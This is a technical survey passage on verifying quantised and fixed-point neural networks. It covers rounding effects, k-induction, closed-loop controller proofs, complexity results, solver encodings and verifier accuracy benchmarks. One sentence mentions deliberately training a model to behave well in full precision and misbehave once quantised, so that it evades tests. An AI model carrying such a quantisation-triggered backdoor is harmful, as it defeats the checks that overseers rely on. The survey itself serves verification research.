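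A quantised network's answers can also depend on how it was converted and which processor runs it. ONNX Runtime sets its scales from a sample of calibration images. When Rane repeated the ResNet50 conversion with a different sample of 256, the two 8-bit versions gave different answers on 3.44% of images, almost as often as either differed from the original. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, kept the file and its scales fixed and ran it on several processors. The answers were identical on all 1,000 images when two processors used the same integer routines, but matched on only 958 to 965 when the routines differed, although accuracy stayed about the same.

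Quantised language models can also change individual answers while their average scores barely move. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared 50 quantised models with their originals. On one set of questions, 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased even where the overall bias score did not change significantly. The 4-bit models changed four to six times as much as the 8-bit ones. The average also hid that bias rose by up to 18.6% for some social groups and fell by up to 14.1% for others. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) found that 4-bit quantisation changed 265 of 9,000 answers to questions about images, with almost no change in accuracy.

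Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, relates how often a model's most likely next token changes to total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the model's probabilities. Across 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models, the share of positions where that token changed was typically about 1.05 times the total variation. A developer can therefore use the probabilities alone to estimate how many choices will change, but not which changes matter.

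When a chatbot picks its words partly at random, some of the changes caused by quantisation are no larger than its normal variation between runs. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) measures both on 562 prompts. Two sampled runs of the same unquantised model received different safety labels on 15.1% of prompts for one model and 18.9% for another. When one of the two runs used a 4-bit version instead, the figures were 18.1% and 19.4%, and neither increase was clearly distinguishable from zero. Without random sampling, rerunning the unquantised model changed nothing, while 8-bit versions changed 3–10% of the labels and left the overall rate about the same.

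These studies all concern accidental changes. But a developer could deliberately train a model to behave well in full precision and misbehave once quantised, and tests of the full-precision model would show nothing wrong.

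## Where a network's structure differs from a controller's

Bounded model checking suits a feed-forward network better than the controllers engineers first used it on, because the network runs once and stops, while a controller runs in an endless loop. The network is harder to check in other ways, because its neurons are nonlinear and it usually has no agreed specification. If its output feeds back into its input, it also has the same looping problems as a controller.

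### A bound that covers the whole run

A digital controller repeats its calculation at every sample for as long as the machine runs. Chaves and colleagues therefore describe their checks for overflow, limit cycles and quantisation error as sound only up to the bound k.

In principle, a large enough bound would let the search find any fault in a controller. A controller whose whole memory is two 16-bit registers has 2³² states, and the shortest path to a fault never repeats a state, so a bound of 2³² samples would be enough, but Abreu and colleagues used bounds of 6 to 31.

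The C code of a feed-forward network also contains loops, over layers, neurons and weights, but the network's size fixes how many times each one runs. The digit classifier of Giacobbe and colleagues, for instance, performs 784 × 64 + 64 × 32 + 32 × 10 = 52,544 multiplications per image. Once the formula contains all of them, there are no later steps where a fault could occur, so "unsatisfiable" means that no input in the region breaks the property.

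If the bound is too small, the unrolled program stops before it reaches the final assertion, so the check can pass without examining the output. Model checkers such as ESBMC can catch this by also checking that every loop has finished. The tool by Song and colleagues also supports k-induction, but for a single pass through a network, k-induction cannot prove more than full unrolling does.

The 31-coefficient filter on which the solver ran out of time is similar to a network in this respect. It has no feedback, so its output depends only on the last 31 inputs, and a completed search to a depth of 31 samples would have ruled out overflow in runs of any length.

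### How a rounding error spreads

In a linear filter, rounding acts like a small extra input. The example filter becomes

y(n) = 0.5·y(n−1) + x(n) + e(n),

where e(n) is the rounding error at step n. Because the filter is linear, its response to the errors simply adds to its response to the real input. The output therefore differs from the exact one by at most e_max · Σ|h_k|, where the h_k are the impulse response. The sum is 2 for this filter, and rounding to nearest gives errors of at most half a step, so the output is never more than one step off unless something overflows. The limit cycle in which this filter sticks at one sixteenth has exactly that size.

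Stronger feedback lets the errors build up. If the coefficient is 63/64 instead of 0.5, the sum is 64 and the output can be 32 steps off. In the format ⟨2,6⟩, 32 steps equal 0.5, and the filter can stay at that value with no input, because 32 × 63/64 = 31.5, which rounds back up to 32.

Rounding the coefficients changes the filter itself, so the engineer has to check its stability again. *Sound and Automated Synthesis of Digital Stabilizing Controllers for Continuous Plants* (2016) describes a controller from the literature that stabilises its plant in theory but not when implemented with 4 integer and 16 fractional bits.

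In a ReLU network, the effect of an error depends on the input. The two-input network from the first section computes f = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂). The table gives three inputs in units of 1/64. In each case, truncation lowers x₁ by 0.9 and x₂ by 0.1.

| x₁, x₂ | Sum in the first neuron, exact | Same sum, truncated inputs | f, exact | f, truncated inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
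| 55.9, 33.1 | 12.5 | 11 | 200.8 | 198 | −2.8 |
| 49.9, 33.1 | 0.5 | −1 | 182.8 | 181 | −1.8 |
| 40.9, 33.1 | −17.5 | −19 | 173.3 | 172 | −1.3 |

At the top input both neurons are on, so f = 3x₁ + x₂ and the error is 3 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 2.8. At the bottom input only the second neuron is on, so f = x₁ + 4x₂ and the error is 0.9 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.3. At the middle input rounding switches the first neuron off, so the exact and truncated versions compute different linear functions. In a linear filter, all three errors would be the same.

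A network is harder to analyse than a filter because it has many more cases. One impulse response describes a filter for every input, whereas a network's 256 ReLU neurons can be on or off in up to 2²⁵⁶ combinations, each with its own linear function, though many of these combinations may be impossible. When a small error switches a neuron on or off, the output does not jump, because a ReLU is continuous at zero and the error stays small.

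Quantisation turns the ReLU from two straight lines into a staircase with up to 256 levels for an 8-bit output. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* concludes that methods designed for the two-line ReLU cannot be applied efficiently to quantised networks.

### What there is to prove

Control engineers largely agree that a controller must keep its values in range, remain stable and not oscillate, whatever its purpose. A tool can have these requirements built in, and they apply to every input sequence in the permitted range.

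No formula defines which images show a 7, so researchers check robustness around sample images. They have to choose where to check because robustness cannot hold everywhere. If we turn an image that the network classifies as 3 into one that it classifies as 7, changing one pixel by one grey level at a time, the classification must change at some step. The images just before and after that step are almost identical but get different classes.

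A classifier check covers only small regions of the input space. In the flower experiments of Sena and colleagues, the largest boxes that were safe for all three species with most word lengths spanned 40% of the range of each of the four measurements. Three such boxes cover at most 3 × 0.4⁴, or about 8%, of the possible inputs. For images the fraction is practically zero. The check does cover the network's whole run for those few inputs, whereas a controller check covers all permitted inputs for a limited time.

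A network that controls a machine can have a physical requirement instead, such as not hitting the car in front, which can make changed decisions easier to accept. In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) studied a cruise-control network that chooses among three accelerations. They point out that any rounding error will flip the choice for some inputs near a decision boundary, so it matters where the flips happen. A flip is harmless if both choices are safe there, but a test of whether the original and quantised networks always agree would still report it as a fault.

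### When the output returns as an input

Suppose a network has to move a cart to position zero. It reads the position x, in steps of its fixed-point format, and the cart then moves by

u = 1.5·ReLU(−x) − 1.5·ReLU(x).

In exact arithmetic the next position is −0.5x, so the cart swings from side to side and comes to rest. If the program instead rounds each product to the nearest step, with ties upward, the product 1.5 at x = 1 becomes 2, and the cart moves to −1. The same error on the other side sends it back to 1, and the cycle repeats forever. Every non-zero whole-number starting position ends in this oscillation, whereas with truncation the cart stops at zero.

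Checking a single pass would show only that the command is half a step too large. To find the oscillation, the formula has to contain two copies of the network and the cart, with the condition that the cart returns to a non-zero starting position. This applies the limit-cycle check for filters to a network with no internal feedback.

Induction can remove the time limit. To prove that the cart never goes more than 10 steps from zero, we can assume that it is within 10 steps now and check one move. The next position is at most 5 steps from zero, so a cart that starts within the range stays there however long the run. For a feed-forward network, by contrast, full unrolling can cover one pass completely.

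Finding a property that every step preserves is usually the hard part. If one step is not enough, the checker can use k-induction, or someone can add invariants, which are further facts about the system. *Combining k-Induction with Continuously-Refined Invariants* (2015) automates both for ordinary programs. One algorithm raises k after each inconclusive attempt, while another generates and refines invariants for it to use.

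For networks, even the query for one step may be too hard to solve. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) reports that existing tools could not in practice check the network and its surroundings together. Its method splits the query into two proofs linked by an intermediate property. The first shows that the network's output always has this property, and the second uses the property to check the surroundings without the network.

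### k-induction on networks

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) applies k-induction to networks that make repeated decisions. Its tool, whiRL 2.0, puts k copies of the network into one query and alternates between bounded model checking, to find a violation, and induction, to prove that none exists. An earlier version used only bounded model checking and could not prove properties of long runs.

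One of the networks, Aurora, decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. It has 30 inputs (three measurements for each of its last ten decisions) and one hidden layer of 48 neurons. A positive output means "send faster", a negative one "send more slowly", and zero "keep the rate".

Amir and colleagues wanted to prove that Aurora eventually increases its sending rate if conditions stay excellent. They searched for a sequence of k consecutive decisions under such conditions, starting from any state, that never increases the rate. No such sequence exists for k = 2, so at least one of any two consecutive decisions must increase the rate. The proof took a few seconds. Proving the matching property for poor conditions required k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours.

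The copies of the network have overlapping inputs, which helps the solver. Consecutive inputs share nine of their ten past observations, and the formula requires the shared values to be equal.

For Pensieve, a network that chooses the resolution of streamed video, k = 1 was enough for a proof, and the queries took about 20 minutes. The proof assumes that each four-second piece of video takes 4 to 15 seconds to download. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) uses a similar pair of queries, with k copies of the network for the search and k + 1 for the induction step.

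These proofs are about real-valued networks and may not hold after quantisation. If Aurora's output is positive but smaller than half a step, rounding to nearest turns it into zero, so the sender keeps its rate instead of sending faster. Repeating the proof with a fixed-point model would show whether this can happen twice in a row, but Amir and colleagues did not do so.

### Fixed-point networks that control a machine

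A closed-loop check also needs a model of the machine being controlled (the plant), which doesn't compute in fixed point. For linear controllers, *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants* (2017) models the controller's rounding because it happens in the real system. Any rounding in the solver's description of the plant is an artefact, so the method uses intervals to allow for it.

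The work on fixed-point neural controllers avoids mixing the two kinds of arithmetic by first proving that the system is safe if the network's output error is at most δ, and then generating fixed-point code whose error stays below δ.

Nexus, the tool Harikishan, Ghosh and Lohar present in *Towards Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems*, calculates a region that contains every state the machine can reach within a limited time, allowing for an error of up to δ in the network's output at each control step. It then looks for a combination of word lengths, up to 32 bits, that keeps the error within δ. For a pendulum balanced by a network with 60 parameters, the calculation of the region covers 20 steps of 0.05 seconds.

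The experiments covered 12 controllers with 60 to 20,800 parameters. With an error of δ = 0.00001, Nexus proved eight systems safe and produced code for seven, the largest of which had 1,820 parameters. With δ = 0.001, it proved seven safe and produced code for five. A mountain-car controller passed only with the smaller error, so precision can determine whether a closed loop passes. Nexus also produced code for one cruise controller only at the smaller δ, but probably because the two searches started from different precisions.

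Teuber and colleagues prove safety over unlimited time. They build on *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), which uses induction over control cycles. An engineer first proves that a set of permitted actions keeps the machine safe forever. A network verifier then shows that the network always outputs a permitted action. Their new work requires the action to remain permitted after an error of up to δ.

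Their introductory example shows that adding bits does not always help. A robot at distance p from a wall chooses a speed v once a second and may only move towards the wall. In exact arithmetic, it is safe if v is never greater than p. But when p is 0, the only safe speed is 0, so any positive error in v, however small, causes a collision.

The robot must therefore be able to reverse. The paper's rule, v = 9.5 − 100/(p + 10), makes it back away at a speed of 0.5 when it is at the wall. Suppose the distance sensor and the speed can each be wrong by 0.25. At the wall, a reading of 0.25 gives a speed of −0.256, and the worst speed error raises this to −0.006, so the robot is still not approaching. With this much tolerance, the generated code needed at most 17 bits and 30 processor cycles, compared with 68 cycles for a 32-bit version.

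A published proof from the earlier cruise-control study had the same weakness, because the actions it permitted were safe only if the car could brake at exactly its maximum rate. Teuber and colleagues had to revise the permitted actions before they could prove anything about a fixed-point controller.

They then checked four networks. The word length in the table is what their code generator needed when every number had the same length.

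| Network | ReLU neurons | Verification without error | Verification with error | Word length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 256 | 2 min | 9 min | 32 bits |
| Cruise control, three choices | 256 | 1 min | 1 min | 32 bits |
| Aircraft, current advice "do not climb" | 270 | 19 min | 27 min | 42 bits |
| Aircraft, current advice "do not descend" | 270 | 16 min | 19 min | 42 bits |

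The two aircraft networks belong to a larger set that advises on avoiding collisions. The full set is unsafe, so the proof covers only these two.

The word lengths are much longer than the 8 bits common in deployed networks. The first cruise controller tolerates an error of 1.0 in its acceleration and still needs 32 bits. This is probably due more to cautious estimates of errors and ranges than to the network, since the tool has to allow for the worst case at every operation. Choosing lengths separately for each number saved only 2–6% of the bits.

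A bit-exact model might justify shorter word lengths, but Teuber and colleagues note that existing bit-vector tools for quantised networks cannot handle the real-valued polynomial conditions in their proofs. No published work appears to combine a bit-exact model of a neural controller of this size with a proof that holds for unlimited time.

These safety proofs also don't rule out small oscillations. The cart in the example above stays within 10 steps of zero forever but never comes to rest. Someone concerned about motor wear would need a separate check for repeated states.

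Trying every input is again an alternative for networks with few inputs. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, make this practical by adding a layer in front of an aircraft network to round its inputs to a limited set of values. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) extends input rounding to the closed loop of aircraft and network and finds the system unsafe. It rounds the inputs and not the weights, so the result is not evidence that low-precision weights made the system unsafe.

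### Networks with feedback inside

A recurrent network keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates with each input and uses in the next calculation. A checker can unroll the network completely if its input sequences always have the same length, but if the network processes an endless stream, the bound matters as much as it does for a controller.

*On Orthogonal Recurrent Neural Networks Quantization* (2024) describes a version of the orthogonal recurrent network that stores its hidden state in fixed point, so each step starts from a rounded result. Because the state can take only finitely many values, a network with constant input must eventually repeat a state, and from then on it either stays in that state or cycles through several.

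*Fixed-Point Performance Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) notes that earlier methods used 3 to 8 bits for feed-forward and convolutional networks, and that recurrent networks are harder to quantise because of their feedback. *On the quantization of recurrent neural networks* (2021) found that 8 bits throughout were not enough for LSTMs, a common recurrent design, and kept more bits for some operations. Both papers evaluate networks by accuracy, so they do not show whether rounding ever sustains an oscillation.

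For one special kind of network, the weights alone are enough to rule out runaway errors, much as the poles are for a filter. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (Li, Leong and Chaffey, 2026) studies networks that repeat one layer until its values settle. Let W be the matrix of feedback weights and I the identity matrix. The margin m is the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of I − W, and the network is sure to settle on a unique answer if m is positive. For a single neuron with feedback weight w, the margin is 1 − w, so the condition is that w is below 1.

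Rounding changes W by some matrix ΔW. Li and colleagues prove that the network still settles, given a suitable step size in the calculation, if

‖ΔW‖ < m,

where ‖ΔW‖ is the most by which ΔW can stretch a vector of length 1. The answer moves by at most ‖ΔW‖/(m − ‖ΔW‖) of its own size. In their digit classifier m was 0.227, and 8-bit weights gave ‖ΔW‖ = 0.035, so the answer could move by at most 18%. The measured change was much smaller. After ordinary quantisation, the versions with three and four bits failed to settle, while those with five or more did. Training with simulated rounding made four bits work too.

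Rounding during the calculation adds a further error at every repetition. If each repetition multiplies the existing error by a factor r below 1 and adds a new error of at most δ, the total eventually stays within δ/(1 − r), however long the network runs. For the filter with coefficient 0.5, this gives 2δ, the same bound as the impulse response gives. The values may still oscillate within that distance of the answer. LSTMs and other ordinary recurrent networks are not designed to guarantee that errors shrink, so a proof about them needs either a fixed sequence length or an invariant.

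## How large a network can be checked, and how far the checkers can be trusted

Exact checks of quantised networks are slow, possibly because the problem is harder in principle than verification over the real numbers, or possibly because the formulas and solvers have been inefficient. Recent theory has largely ruled out the first reason for networks with ordinary word lengths, and better formulas have cut some run times from hours to seconds. However, the networks in these experiments are still small, and the checkers themselves sometimes give wrong answers.

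### Is a quantised network harder to verify in principle?

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the worst-case effort of solving them grows with their size. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a certificate short enough to check quickly. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and is almost certainly larger.

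For a network over the rational numbers, deciding whether some input violates a linear property is NP-complete. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* that the problem is PSPACE-hard for quantised networks with bit-vector properties. They took this as evidence that quantised networks are harder to verify, and as part of the reason tools for them could handle only smaller networks. Others repeated the claim, including Sena and colleagues, who write that quantisation has been proven to make verification computationally harder.

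Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer show in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that the problem is NP-complete for both linear and bit-vector properties if the network is already quantised. It is in NP because a guessed input can be checked by running the network on it and seeing whether the output breaks the property. For the digit classifier of Giacobbe and colleagues, the certificate is an image of 784 × 8 = 6,272 bits, and checking it takes one run of the network.

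The proof for rational networks is less direct, because a rational input could have any number of digits. It guesses which ReLUs are on. Once these are fixed, the network is a linear function, so linear programming can quickly find a suitable input of limited length if there is one.

To show that the problem is also NP-hard, Alsmann and colleagues build logical formulas out of neurons. If s is the sum of three inputs that are each 0 or 1, then

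ReLU(ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1))

is 1 when at least one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Another neuron adds the results of n such clauses and subtracts n − 1, so it outputs 1 only if every clause is true. The construction uses weights such as 0, 1/2 and 1, which any useful format stores exactly, so rounding does not disturb it.

The problem can become harder when the network has exact rational weights and the word length is given as a separate number in binary. The word length 1,048,576 takes only 21 binary digits, but an input of that length has more than a million bits. The input is then far longer than the problem description, so it is no longer a short certificate.

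Henzinger and colleagues use these long words as truth tables. For example, the statement "for every x there is a y such that exactly one of the two is true" needs only two-bit words, with one bit for each possible value of x. The network outputs the constant 01 for x, and y comes from a free input. The property requires the bitwise exclusive-or of x and y to be 11, which y = 10 satisfies. Each further "for every" variable doubles the word length, so a statement with 20 of them needs words of 1,048,576 bits. Deciding statements of this kind is PSPACE-complete, but deployed networks use words of perhaps 4 to 32 bits.

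| Setting | Linear property | Bit-vector property |
|---|---|---|
| Network already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Word length given separately, fixed point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Word length given separately, floating point with a fixed exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Word length given separately, any floating point | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, exact class unknown |

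The results for linear properties in the last three rows assume that quantising the network takes polynomial time. That assumption is doubtful for extremely long words, because 1/3 rounded to a million bits is a million-bit number. The result for networks that are already quantised does not need it.

Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound tools for quantised networks are feasible without any asymptotic overhead compared with real-valued solvers. This conclusion goes further than their theorems. Two NP-complete problems can be translated into each other with only polynomial growth in size, but that growth can still turn a check of minutes into one of weeks. The theorems remove a reason to expect quantised networks to be much harder to check, but they do not show how long a solver will take.

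### Run times with bit-vectors

Giacobbe and colleagues reported that the median time per image rose from 18 minutes at 6 bits to 8 hours and 58 minutes at 10 bits. This is a 30-fold increase, so each extra bit more than doubled the time on average. Their checks of a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons timed out at 7 bits and above.

Sena and colleagues found that run time did not rise steadily above 16 bits on their much smaller flower and vowel networks. Their checks of the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 hidden neurons each, also finished, perhaps because four fractional bits allow few distinct inputs.

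The best solver depends on the formula. Henzinger and colleagues used Boolector because Yices and two other solvers had done much worse in experiments by Giacobbe and colleagues. But Sena and colleagues found that Yices was usually faster than Boolector on the formulas that ESBMC generates from C code, sometimes by a factor of 100. They suspect the reason is that these formulas combine bit-vectors with arrays, a combination that Yices handles well. One solver timing out is therefore weak evidence that a network is too large to check.

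### Three ways to shrink the formula

Henzinger and colleagues first use simple interval arithmetic to compute a range for every neuron. They then shorten the formula in three ways, two of which depend on these ranges.

The first removes branches that can never occur, much as the ranges of Sena and colleagues do for an ordinary ReLU. A neuron with a 6-bit output has a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 63, and the solver must branch on each. If the sum always lies between 5 and 40, neither limit is needed. If it lies between −10 and 40, only the lower limit is needed. The paper's printed rule for dropping both limits reverses the bounds, and would also drop the lower limit in the second case. Anyone who reimplements the method from the text will need to correct the rule.

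The second gives each sum only the bits it needs. For a sum of 784 products of 6-bit numbers, the general formula reserves 23 bits, but 10 are enough if the range analysis shows that the sum stays between −300 and 500.

The third reuses multiplications. If one neuron needs 3x and another needs 6x, the formula can compute 3x once and shift it left by one bit. Such overlaps are common at low precision. If each pixel feeds 64 neurons and a 6-bit weight has 64 possible values, about 23 of the 64 weights would repeat an earlier one even if all values were equally likely.

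The main test used a 6-bit digit classifier. The baseline was the formula of Giacobbe and colleagues, which already adds products in a balanced tree. Boolector relies on a simpler solver for Boolean logic, and the test tried two of these, Lingeling and the newer CaDiCaL. The table shows how many images each combination decided.

| Change allowed per pixel, in grey levels | Images | Old formula, Lingeling | Old formula, CaDiCaL | New formula, CaDiCaL |
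|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 63 | 92 | 99 |
| 2 | 99 | 0 | 20 | 94 |
| 3 | 96 | 0 | 2 | 71 |
| 4 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 54 |

The median time fell from 8,803 seconds to 2,798 with CaDiCaL, a newer Boolean solver, and to 5 with the new formula. The advertised speed-up of three orders of magnitude therefore includes a factor of three from the solver. The medians count only checks that finished, and many harder checks finished with the new formula, so its advantage on the same images is probably larger.

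Removing branches accounts for almost all of the improvement. With all three techniques, the checker decided 318 of the 391 images. Without the reuse of multiplications it decided 316, and without the shorter sums 315. Without branch removal it decided only 88, fewer than the 115 decided using the old formula and the same Boolean solver. The other two techniques may therefore make the checker less effective when used without branch removal. Henzinger and colleagues suggest that they create extra dependencies between variables, which hinder the quick search that Boolector runs first.

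### Integer programming

QVIP, Zhang and colleagues' tool, replaces bit-vectors with integer linear constraints. It gives each neuron one binary variable for every value its output can take, and requires exactly one to be true. Two inequalities link the chosen value to the neuron's sum. A 6-bit neuron needs 64 of these variables, but range analysis can remove many of them.

In their example, a neuron computes (9x₁ − 20x₂)/16, rounded and limited to values from 0 to 63, where x₁ lies between 6 and 14 and x₂ between 0 and 6. The largest possible value is 126/16 = 7.875, which rounds to 8, and negative results become 0. The output can therefore only be a whole number from 0 to 8, so nine variables are enough.

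Zhang and colleagues compared QVIP with the improved bit-vector checker on 6-bit digit classifiers. Both tools ran on a single processor thread, with a limit of two hours per image.

| Hidden neurons | Change allowed per pixel | Bit-vector checker | QVIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 64 | 4 | 54.6% | 100% |
| 100 | 1 | 83.7% | 100% |
| 100 | 4 | 0% | 80.8% |
| 64, then 32 | 1 | 42% | 98% |
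| 64, then 32 | 4 | 0% | 20.4% |

On the 64-neuron network, the bit-vector checker took 8,555 seconds to finish 315 checks, while QVIP took about 14 seconds for the same checks. Adding a second layer of 32 neurons made checking harder for both tools than adding 36 neurons to the first layer, which suggests that a network's depth affects the difficulty more than its size alone.

The two papers disagree about how many hidden layers the 64-neuron network has, though Zhang and colleagues took it from Henzinger and colleagues. The technical report describes a second hidden layer of 32 neurons, which matches its figure of 52,650 parameters. Zhang and colleagues list only one hidden layer, which would give 50,890. The run times fit the one-layer version better, because the bit-vector checker decided more than half of the images on this network at four grey levels but none on the network that certainly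 had both layers. If Zhang and colleagues are right, the earlier speed-ups apply to an easier network than the technical report describes.

QVIP handled 8-bit and 10-bit networks more easily than 4-bit and 6-bit ones. On the networks with two hidden layers, with changes of up to six grey levels and 28 threads, it finished 26% of the checks at 4 bits and 4% at 6 bits. It finished all of them at 8 and 10 bits, in about a second or less on average. Zhang and colleagues found that checks are hardest when the permitted change is close to the largest one the network can withstand. Their 8-bit and 10-bit networks were more robust, so six grey levels was probably well below that limit. On the 6-bit network, the share of checks finished rose again to 74.5% at 30 grey levels, where counterexamples are easier to find.

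Mistry, Saha and Biswas (2022), in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, use one integer variable for each rounded result instead of many yes-or-no variables. To shift a number right by F bits and round down, they divide it by 2^F to get a value v, and require the integer result q to satisfy

v − c ≤ q ≤ v, where 1 − 2^(−F) ≤ c < 1.

For example, shifting 55 right by two bits gives v = 13.75. With c = 0.75, q must lie between 13 and 13.75, so it can only be 13. The method also lets each neuron have its own fixed-point format.

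Their evaluation included digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each (about 269,000 parameters) and one with ten hidden layers of ten neurons each. The method was usually about ten times as fast as the bit-vector encodings they compared it with, and it decided more instances on most benchmarks.

It models overflow only as saturation because the solvers have no operation for wrap-around, but one extra integer variable would be enough to add one. An 8-bit register that wraps around stores the number r for which the sum equals 256m + r, where m is the extra variable and r lies between −128 and 127.

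### Small numbers that matter to the solver

Both integer methods use Gurobi, which accepts solutions that break a constraint by up to a set tolerance. The default tolerance is 10^(−6), and the strictest is 10^(−9).

Gurobi's tolerance matters when choosing the constant c. Mistry and colleagues recommend c = 1 − 2^(−2B) for words of B bits. When v is a whole number, the constraint then rules out the wrong answer v − 1 by a margin of only 2^(−2B). At 8 bits, the margin is about 0.000015, which is larger than the default tolerance. At 16 bits, it is about 2 × 10^(−10), which is smaller than the strictest tolerance, so Gurobi could accept a result that is one step too low. Their theorem also allows a smaller constant, c = 1 − 2^(−F), which avoids the problem by leaving a larger margin, 1/16 for a shift of four bits.

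The worked examples in the same paper contain a different mistake. They give the range of a signed 8-bit number as −256 to 255, which is the range of nine bits, although the general formula in the text is correct. A checker with the wider range would not saturate a value such as 200, which an 8-bit device would reduce to 127, so it could approve a network that fails on the device.

Small margins matter in QVIP too. Gurobi does not support strict inequalities, so Zhang and colleagues replace "less than zero" with "at most −ε", where ε is smaller than the smallest step by which the expression can change. In their example that step is 1/16, so ε does not have to be very small.

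### How these networks compare with deployed ones

Published neuron counts can make the networks look larger than they are. Zhang and colleagues say that QVIP scales to networks with 894 neurons, but 784 of these are the pixels of the input image, so only 110 neurons compute anything.

Networks are better compared by their number of parameters. A microcontroller with one mebibyte of memory has room for about a million 8-bit weights, roughly 20 times as many as the digit classifier of Henzinger and colleagues has. ResNet50, the image classifier in several of the quantisation studies, has about 25 million parameters, nearly 500 times as many as the digit classifier, and Llama3 8B has about 150,000 times as many. Llama3 8B also takes sequences of words as input, and a small change is harder to define for these than for an image.

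The methods may therefore be useful for small controllers and sensors well before they can handle image recognition in a car. Zhang and colleagues say that they designed QVIP for safety-critical devices with limited resources, and that larger networks may need approximations that cannot decide every case.

The figures above date from 2022 or earlier, and better solvers and hardware have probably raised the limits. But the later studies by Teuber and colleagues and by Debbas and colleagues, which bound rounding errors instead of modelling each one, also used small networks.

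### Testing verifiers on programs with known answers

Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0 to test whether checkers give correct answers. It contains 912 C programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each program comes with a property and the expected verdict, and about half of the properties are false.

They established the expected verdicts in several ways. For functions of one number, they tried every 32-bit floating-point input. Other networks were built to have a known answer, such as those that encode a logical formula known to be satisfiable or unsatisfiable. For networks from an existing verification competition, they replayed the published counterexamples in the C code. This confirmed 206 of 208 violations, and they removed the other two properties. The 125 "safe" verdicts for the competition networks are less certain because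 they come from tools that ignore rounding.

Eight software verifiers then had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory for each program.

| Tool | Correct | Wrongly "unsafe" | Wrongly "safe" | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
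| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. They usually gave no verdict, and 22% of the verdicts they did give were wrong. All the errors came from four of the eight tools, and all but ten were false reports of a fault, which a replay would expose. PeSCo made the other ten errors, giving wrong "safe" verdicts on networks that encode logical formulas.

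Mathematical functions caused many of the errors. Of the 225 wrong verdicts, 139 concerned programs for single mathematical or activation functions, such as the exponential or tanh. The C standard does not fix the exact result of these functions, and many verifiers have no complete model of them. When Manino and colleagues added the source code of a standard mathematical library, almost all of CBMC's and Pinaka's wrong verdicts on the affected programs disappeared. But CPAChecker and PeSCo, which had given almost no verdicts on these programs, now gave mostly wrong ones.

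ESBMC once had a more serious fault, an error in its k-induction that nobody noticed until the first version of NeuroCodeBench appeared. When Manino and colleagues ran old versions of the tool on the new collection, those from 2022 and 2023 gave many wrong "safe" verdicts because of this error. The 2024 version made no errors, the 2025 version gave 231 correct verdicts and 10 wrong ones, and the 2026 version made no errors but solved only 114 programs. A newer version is not always better, so a report of a proof should name the exact version used.

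Manino and colleagues help to develop ESBMC, though they left it unchanged for the study and published its past errors.

### One layer at a time

The tools did best on single layers with 2 to 10 inputs, where their average success rate was 42%. The average was below 10% for every group of complete networks. In one group, ESBMC decided 16 of 108 properties, ten of them on the smallest networks, which have about 70 parameters. On the larger networks in that group, it found violations but never proved a property.

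CBMC did better than the averages suggest on three groups of complete networks, including controllers trained by trial and error, where it gave 180 correct verdicts and no wrong ones. But 305 of its 371 correct verdicts across the whole collection reported violations, so it is much better at finding faults than at proving their absence.

The collection also exposed a mistake in an earlier proof that network verification is NP-hard. The proof used a small group of neurons to force an input to be close to 0 or 1, but Manino and colleagues noticed that its condition holds for every input between 0 and 1. They replaced the condition with x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0, which holds only at 0 and 1.

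### What carries over to fixed-point checks

NeuroCodeBench contains only floating-point code, so the error rates measured on it do not apply directly to quantised networks. A fixed-point ReLU network needs no mathematical library, which removes a major source of wrong verdicts. A lookup table for tanh or the sigmoid has the same advantage, because the checker has access to every stored value.

It also seems possible to check larger networks when the code is fixed-point. ESBMC was often impractical for floating-point networks with a few hundred parameters, but Sena and colleagues used it to decide a property of fixed-point ACAS Xu networks with about 13,000 parameters. The comparison is rough, since they generally ran ESBMC without a time limit and used a very coarse fixed-point format.

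The k-induction error could also affect fixed-point checks, because it was unrelated to floating-point arithmetic. It probably did not affect the word-length experiments of Sena and colleagues, because their published command does not turn on k-induction. But anyone who used k-induction in QNNVerifier with a faulty version of ESBMC should repeat the proof.

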